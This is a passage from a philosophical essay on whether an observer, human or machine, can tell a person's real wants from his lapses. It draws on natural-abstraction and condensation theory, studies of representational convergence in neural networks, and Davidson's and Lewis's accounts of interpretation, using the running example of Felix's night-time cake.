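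This gives some support to the idea that human values are a natural abstraction, or at least that the ordinary concept of a want is one. People who watch others have good reason to form that concept, and Gergely's experiment with one-year-olds suggests that they start early. But the argument depends on the judges agreeing, and Evans and colleagues found people almost evenly divided over what one agent preferred. If the judges divide evenly over Felix, with no pattern to who takes which side, there is no common verdict for a machine to learn. Even when they agree, the latent is their verdict on Felix, which could be wrong if there is a fact about what he wants.

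### Critics, and a rival theory

Critics of Wentworth's program have mostly questioned whether his results apply to real minds. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separated the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from a further hypothesis about how to describe those abstractions mathematically. They wrote out proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results and criticized the program's progress, methods and relevance to AI safety. They were not convinced that more theory was a good way to test the hypothesis. Wentworth largely accepted that some of his key claims lacked theoretical support, and said he had been overexcited when he made at least one of them.

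The 2025 theorem provides some of the missing support, since its proof is short and allows for errors. It doesn't show that people or machines explain the world with variables that satisfy mediation, or that their predictions agree closely enough. Critics have also asked what evidence would count against the hypothesis if its defenders don't treat learners with unusual concepts as counterexamples.

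The mathematician Sam Eisenstat has developed a related theory called condensation. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it by imagining an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks tagged with the questions they help to answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and a set of notebooks is better if the clerk has to fetch less text. If a notebook on fluids and a notebook on populations both explained differential equations, a visitor with questions about both would make the clerk carry the same explanation twice. It is better to put the explanation in a third notebook with both tags.

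*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small numerical example. A fair coin decides whether three words will be about animals or tools, and each word is then one of two possibilities, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic carries one bit, and each word carries one more once we know the topic. If we store each word separately, each takes 2 bits, so looking up two words means reading 4 bits. If we store the topic once, tagged with all three words, and store each word's remaining bit separately, looking up two words means reading 3 bits, the least possible.

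Eisenstat proved that any two sets of notebooks that come close enough to the minimum must contain approximately the same concepts. Like Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, this makes agreement between minds a consequence of how well they organize what they know. According to Demski, Eisenstat nevertheless finds Wentworth's approach too objective and prefers to talk about what different agents have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. Demski points out that the mathematics still describes conditions under which there is a correct set of latent variables.

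If Greta applied condensation to Felix, she might put his taste for salad in a notebook tagged with every meal and his weakness for cake in one tagged only with night meals. The tags would show where each applies but not which was a mistake, since a general fault such as impatience would have many tags and a wish for something at bedtime would have few. One commenter on Demski's post went further and doubted that methods like these are "obviously at all relevant to the nature of agency, or values".

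Demski notes that a perfect set of notebooks doesn't always exist, and that the theory ignores how much thinking the clerk has to do. The theory also has few applications so far. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) gives an example in which the latent variables are the biases of dice, and says less artificial examples would be helpful. Kirchner calculated scores for features extracted from language models. In a test with concepts Kirchner had planted, a standard extraction method got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score. But Kirchner did not test whether two sets of features with good scores agree, as Eisenstat's theorem implies they do.

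### Do real networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence from existing neural networks. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as networks become larger and more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and two inputs are close if their lists are similar. We can't directly compare lists from different networks, but we can check whether the same inputs are close together in each network.

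Huh and colleagues compared a vision network with language models on 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten pictures that the vision network put closest to the picture and the ten captions that a language model put closest to the caption, and counted how many pairs were on both lists. They found more overlap for more capable language models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with larger collections. With 1,024 pairs, the average overlap was 0.135, or between one and two of the ten neighbors, compared with about 0.01 by chance. With 15 million pairs, it fell to 0.008. In a small collection, two networks may both place one picture of a car nearest to another because there are hardly any other cars. In a large one, the nearest neighbor might be a car in the same pose for the vision network, but a caption about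 the same model of car for the language model. The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They concluded that pictures and text give networks the same broad categories but different fine structure. They also found that overlap increases with more capable language models but levels off for recent ones.

Networks can also look more alike than they are for statistical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers get higher scores by chance on many measures of similarity. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and networks with more layers have more chances of a good match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for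 both effects by randomly re-pairing the pictures and captions many times and measuring how high the scores went by chance. After the correction, the correlation between language models' capability and their similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the whole arrangement of inputs, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of the overlap between nearest neighbors. They proposed that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

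Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict that drop from features of the individual models, and they think it can come from applying the correction to the best match over all layers. When they compared middle layers or last layers instead, the trend kept its original direction, so they consider it an open question whether whole arrangements converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that neural networks share the same set of shortest links connecting all the inputs. Shi and colleagues examined this result and found that about 88 percent of the shared links were between an input and its nearest neighbor, so this measure mostly repeats the one that Huh and colleagues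 used.

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for convergence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no consensus about what networks are converging to. Koepke and colleagues think it is much weaker than later work has suggested. The numbers support a middle position. Networks agree on coarse categories well beyond chance, but nobody has shown that they agree on fine distinctions. Whether eating a particular slice of cake was a mistake looks more like a fine distinction than a coarse one.

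*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more philosophical problem. Even if two networks arrange their inputs in the same way, we need a further principle to tell us what the arrangements represent. For example, both networks might contain a neuron that fires for cats and for foxes at dusk, but that match wouldn't settle what the neuron represents.

The measures of similarity have a more specific weakness for preferences, because reversing the sign of every number in a network's representation changes neither the distances nor the nearest neighbors. A network that gave high numbers to what Felix wants and one that gave high numbers to what he wants to avoid could therefore match perfectly on every measure that Huh, Koepke, Gröger, Shi and their colleagues used.

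These experiments also concern pictures, captions and video, not goals. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) comes closer because it tests networks that learn to predict what will happen after an action. It describes this extension of the hypothesis as largely unexplored. If such networks converged, we could expect them to make the same predictions about what happens when Felix opens the fridge, but they could do so without representing what he hopes to find in it.

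## Are the remaining assumptions normative?

Felix's friends tell Greta that he is weak-willed and not really fond of cake. His behavior, the concepts people share and a preference for simple explanations may not settle whether they are right, so what kind of claim are they making? They might be reporting a fact about Felix, like his height, or applying a rule that comes with the word "want", or giving their opinion about how he should live.

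### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. "Smokers die younger" doesn't imply that anyone ought to stop smoking unless we add that people ought to avoid dying young. Armstrong and Mindermann think inferring preferences raises the same problem. Felix's behavior corresponds to the "is" and his reward function to the "ought", and we can't infer his reward function from his behavior without an assumption about his planner.

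Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to human observers as well as machines, yet people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They hope that a few of these assumptions, with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest.

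However, an assumption can be impossible to deduce from observation without being a value judgment. To conclude from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow, we have to assume that the future will resemble the past. We can't deduce that assumption from our observations, but it isn't a judgment about what is good or reasonable.

"Few people want to be ill" is likewise a claim about people, and it could be true or false whatever anyone thinks of illness. "Eating what you will regret is a mistake" sets a standard. Armstrong and Mindermann call both kinds of assumption normative, but only the claim about mistakes looks like an "ought".

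We can also describe a standard without accepting it. A spectator who thinks chess is a waste of time can still report that a player moved a bishop illegally. Greta might report that Felix falls short of his own standards, whatever she thinks of dieting. Her report wouldn't imply that he ought to have salad, just as "the thief wants the necklace" doesn't imply that he ought to have it. Greta makes a normative judgment when she decides what to buy. She could believe that Felix is weak-willed and keep cake in the fridge anyway, because she thinks adults should be free to make their own mistakes.

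But the spectator can check the move against a rule book, whereas Felix's standards aren't written down. We have to infer them from the same actions, words and feelings that we are trying to divide into wants and mistakes. Greta's report is a plain description only if some fact about Felix sets the standard for him, as the rule book does for the game.

People can draw on their own experience, which the observer in the theorems lacks. Armstrong suggests that we understand others largely by empathy, projecting our own preferences and beliefs onto them. Someone who has often eaten cake at midnight and regretted it may guess that Felix is the same. This is an ordinary inference from one case to another, and it may be wrong. It also assumes that she has correctly separated her own wants from her lapses.

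### Reasonableness as part of having desires

Davidson thought that being largely reasonable is part of having beliefs and desires, just as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. As Ellis explains Davidson's view, we attribute beliefs to people to make sense of what they do, so any set of beliefs must be mostly consistent and rational. On this view, if Felix weren't largely reasonable, he would have no desires to interpret, so an interpreter who uses the principle of charity is neither being kind to him nor guessing that he is sensible. Philosophers call this a constitutive view, because it makes reasonableness part of what constitutes a mind.

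In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds in both Davidson and Dennett the bolder idea that an ideal interpreter's judgment about what someone believes and wants can't differ from the truth. He compares this to the view that something is morally good if and only if an ideally impartial observer would judge it good. Dennett's ideal interpreter, as Byrne describes her, interprets people as we ordinarily do, but she never loses concentration or misapplies our unspoken rules, and she may even use hidden cameras. If Felix's ears turn red when he picks up a salad in front of his colleagues, and ordinary people would count that as a sign of embarrassment, she takes it into account. On this view, if she then judges that Felix is weak-willed, her judgment is true.

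As Byrne points out, this can't be a complete account of what beliefs are, since the interpreter has beliefs of her own. It also doesn't guarantee an answer about Felix. If the rules of interpretation allow both readings, it is indeterminate which one is true of him.

Lewis also thought that charity was part of the concept of belief, but he defined belief and desire by six common-sense principles, such as charity, rationality and truthfulness, rather than by what an interpreter would say. His all-knowing interpreter was only a way of dramatizing the problem. Whatever fits the principles well enough counts as someone's beliefs and desires. Common sense also includes the factual claim that almost every human being has states that fit them. Karl could be an exception and have no beliefs, but any beliefs he does have must more or less fit the principles.

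Lewis's principle of charity contains the word "ought". Interpreters should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire, in the interpreters' own opinion. Lewis expected someone to object that this relies on mere opinion, and answered, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

He then refined the principle to allow for the differences between Karl's life and ours. The same way of learning from evidence and the same basic values should lead to roughly our attitudes given our lives, and roughly Karl's given his. Greta can therefore also consider Felix's history. If his father died young of heart disease, most people in his place would want to protect their health, which favors the weak-willed reading. If he grew up in a family of bakers and now works with colleagues who make fun of anyone who eats cake, the embarrassed reading looks better.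 Either history is compatible with what Felix does at lunch and at night.

On this view, the remaining assumptions are partly normative, because applying them requires an opinion about what it is reasonable to want. But an interpreter who gives them up is no longer talking about desires.

### Could there be a missing constraint?

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He thought it hopeless to deny that the truth conditions of whole sentences leave open what the individual words refer to. He also accepted that when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he wouldn't accept that two interpretations could satisfy all the principles perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes or wants. If anyone proved that the known principles allowed this, he said, it would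 show only that we hadn't yet found all of them.

Lewis called this a "Credo", a statement of faith, and said that no proof could persuade him otherwise. His attitude is defensible, because someone who is more certain that Karl has definite beliefs than that a list of six principles is complete should doubt the list. Lewis suspected that his own list was incomplete. Under one of his principles, Karl's words normally reveal his beliefs. Lewis thought there should be a similar principle for desires, although he couldn't see how to state it. Such a principle would give Greta a reason to believe Felix when he says he is trying to give up cake.

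Lewis's reply doesn't settle Felix's case, because no interpretation of Felix fits perfectly. The weak-willed and embarrassed readings each attribute a daily mistake to him, and the contented reading doesn't easily explain why he says in the morning that he wishes he hadn't eaten the cake. So he is more like the compulsive thief than like someone with two perfect interpretations, and Lewis was willing to leave such cases indeterminate.

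We could break the tie by adding a seventh principle, that people want to be healthy. This hardly seems part of what "want" means, since someone who doesn't care about his health still wants other things. The principle seems to be either a generalization about people, which has exceptions, or an opinion about what is worth wanting.

Some philosophers reject the constitutive view. The mildest objection is Ellis's, that Davidson never gave independent support for it. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional doubts about whether there is an external world, or whether other people have minds, couldn't arise. He thinks they obviously can, and concludes that charity isn't a requirement. Defenders of Davidson could answer that the doubts arise but rest on a confusion.

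Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, accepts that translators need charity when they begin work on an unknown language, but he treats it as a special case of a broader rule that they should attribute beliefs and practices they can explain. They may attribute a foolish belief if they can say how someone came to hold it. By this rule, Greta should ask whether Felix is more likely to be giving in to a craving at the end of a tiring day or hiding his tastes from his colleagues. To answer, she would have to learn more about how people and their brains work.

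### Facts about evolution and the brain

One proposal uses natural selection to identify mistakes. Some apparent biases may be the best a limited brain could do in our ancestors' conditions, so we could count as mistakes only the cases where an old method fails in new surroundings. Armstrong and Mindermann mention research along these lines, but they say that carrying it out would be extremely difficult, and that it assumes people want roughly what evolution favored, which they reject. People who use contraception are a counterexample. A taste for sugar probably helped our ancestors when food was scarce, which may explain why Felix likes cake, but it doesn't show that his diet is a mistake.

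Wentworth and Lorell point out that people often talk as if they could be wrong about their own values, as when someone says, "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I was just doing what my parents expected." If people learn about their values, they need evidence, and evidence consists of facts. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposes that the brain treats its reward signals, which underlie feelings such as pleasure and disgust, as that evidence. Information would then cross Hume's gap between facts and values whenever something feels good or bad.

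Suppose a man enjoys escamoles, a Mexican dish, and concludes that he values them. He then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. But he knows that he would be disgusted by the thought of eating any insect, so he decides that the feeling reveals little about his values. Lorell compares this to seeing a wet sidewalk, which suggests rain much less strongly once we notice that the sprinklers are on.

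We can apply the same reasoning to Felix, with made-up numbers. Suppose he starts out 50 percent confident that he values cake at night. If he values it, he will enjoy a slice 90 percent of the time, whether or not he is tired. If he doesn't, he will still enjoy it 90 percent of the time when he is tired, because sugar is pleasant then, but only 10 percent of the time when he isn't. He is tired every other night, so if he doesn't value cake, he will enjoy it on 50 percent of nights. After enjoying a slice, he should be 64 percent confident that he values cake (0.9 divided by 1.4). If he then remembers that he was tired, his confidence should go back to 50 percent, because when he is tired he is equally likely to enjoy cake whether or not he values it.

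The calculation is sound, but it relies on the model we gave Felix at the start of how values produce rewards. With a different model, he could treat pleasure as a reliable sign of value at night and assume that shame blocks pleasure at the shop. Tired nights would then count in favor of cake, and a joyless slice at the shop would be no evidence either way. The reward signals correspond to behavior in Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, and the model corresponds to the planner. For any set of values and any record of rewards, there is some model under which those values would produce those rewards. Nobody treats all these models as equally likely, but a monk who distrusts every pleasure uses nearly the reverse of the usual one.

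A commenter on *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* raised the case of a sadist who enjoys hurting people but avoids it because he doesn't endorse it. The commenter suggested that hurting people might still be one of his values, traded off against others. The reply was that Wentworth and Lorell meant something different. They could treat the sadist's pleasure, like disgust at eating insects, as a built-in reaction that is weak evidence about his values. But a sadist who endorsed his cruelty could call his pity the built-in reaction. The two men might have the same feelings and differ only in which one they discount.

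For Lorell, what these values correspond to in the world, if anything, is a further question. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* answers that they are fictional in the same sense as Harry Potter. We can learn about him and have true or false beliefs about him, but only through books and films, and there is no physical boy behind them. This makes values less like a hidden fact about the brain than the word "evidence" suggests. It also leaves room for indeterminacy, since a novel may never mention its hero's blood type. Lewis similarly likened the problem of people with indeterminate attitudes to deciding what is true in a story that contradicts itself.

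There are also several facts about the brain that we could identify with a person's values. Research on decision-making suggests that people may represent both how good they expect an action's results to be and how rewarding an outcome is in itself. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that identifying a person's values with either of these is incomplete, because reward plays another role in how humans and other animals think. If Felix expects salad to be better for him but finds cake more rewarding when he eats it, Greta would favor salad if she went by the first representation and cake if she went by the second.

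The main objection to the empirical view is that someone has to choose which fact about the brain counts as a want, and brain scans can't settle that choice. But scientists often identify an everyday thing with a physical one, and we don't usually call that a value judgment. They identified temperature in a gas with the average energy of its molecules because this explained nearly everything people already knew about hot and cold. If activity in one brain system explained nearly everything we already say about wants, including most people's clear judgments about what is a want and what is a slip, we would have good reason to say that this system produces our wants. We might then be able to use it to settle unclear cases such as Felix's, much as we use chemical tests to settle whether a yellow nugget is gold.

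Lewis wouldn't have let such discoveries into the definition of desire. He excluded scientific findings beyond common sense from his principles because he thought including them would amount to "changing the subject". He had no objection to using them as facts about Karl. On his view, a brain scan can show that Felix is in a certain state, but we need common sense to judge whether that state is a want.

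Jade is a less encouraging example than gold. Chemists found that people had been using the word for two different minerals. The discovery didn't settle whether both were really jade, and people kept using the name for both. If neuroscientists found that one system produced Felix's cravings and another produced his plans, they would have explained why we find his case confusing. Greta would still have to decide which system to serve, and with both well understood, her decision would look much more like a judgment about what is good for him.

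### Letting Felix decide

Greta could ask Felix, who might think carefully about his eating and tell her that the cake is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't simply rely on such answers, because they can depend on the order of the questions and the arguments people have just heard, and because people tend to have blind spots about their own biases. The same person may say he wants to eat less cake after answering questions about heart disease, but be more relaxed about it after questions about holidays.

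Cultural differences matter when outsiders judge Felix, but they matter less if he is the only judge, since his upbringing is part of the person whose wants we are trying to find. It matters more how much his own answers vary. If he says he wants salad however Greta words the question, the effect of question order on other people's answers is only weak evidence against believing him. Armstrong and Mindermann report that answers vary, but not by how much for wants as simple as Felix's.

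If his answers do vary, he could reflect until they settle down. Philosophers sometimes call this seeking reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and particular judgments to each other until they agree. Felix might start with the principle that health comes first, notice that he doesn't regret his birthday cake, and weaken the principle. But he could instead keep the principle and decide that he ought to regret the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann count this method among the proposals that philosophers have left underdefined and still dispute. When his views change, it may be unclear whether he has discovered what he wanted all along or started to want something else.

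Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post about learning preferences, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Both reflect the same preferences, but the biases may differ. For example, people tend to be less impatient when they state a preference than when they act on it. Any difference between the two is then probably due to bias. Felix eats cake at night but approves of salad at both meals, so this method suggests that he is weak-willed.

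This method depends on Felix's preferences staying the same while his biases change. If he is embarrassed, his approval is the biased part, because he is speaking to someone who might disapprove of cake. Martin expected such a method to still need some labeled examples of biases, though perhaps fewer, and thought only experiments could show how many. Anonymous questionnaires could help by removing the audience, but only if Felix isn't also embarrassed in front of himself.

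Greta could also do as Felix says without treating his answer as evidence. She might think that people should decide what is in their own fridge, whether or not there is a fact about what they want. This is explicitly a moral rule. She would still have to decide when to ask, because at midnight he asks for cake and at breakfast he asks her to stop buying it.

### What would count against each view

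These views have different implications for Felix, and different evidence would count against them.

| Where the dividing line comes from | What this implies about Felix | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions we bring to his behavior | He is weak-willed relative to assumptions that most of us share | A method that found the usual line between wants and mistakes without any such assumption |
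| The concept of desire | He is weak-willed if that reading best fits the principles of interpretation, and it is indeterminate if others fit equally well | A clear case of someone who has desires but is thoroughly unreasonable |
| Facts about the brain | He is weak-willed if his nightly cake comes from something other than the system that produces wants | Evidence that the brain has no such system, or has one that conflicts with our clearest judgments |
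| His own considered judgment | He is weak-willed if he would say so after careful thought | Answers that keep changing with the time of day or the wording of the question |

Davidson would deny that Paul really longs to get wet, and Lewis could accept such a desire only as a rare exception, so Paul is a doubtful example of the thoroughly unreasonable person in the second row. A community of people like Paul would be a better test, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that its members really wanted the opposite of everything they pursued.

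The evidence on the other rows is incomplete. The people Evans and colleagues questioned split almost evenly, which suggests that our shared assumptions don't settle every case. The brain's organization is still an open question. Felix's answers would be the easiest evidence to collect, since Greta could ask him the same question at breakfast and at midnight for a month.
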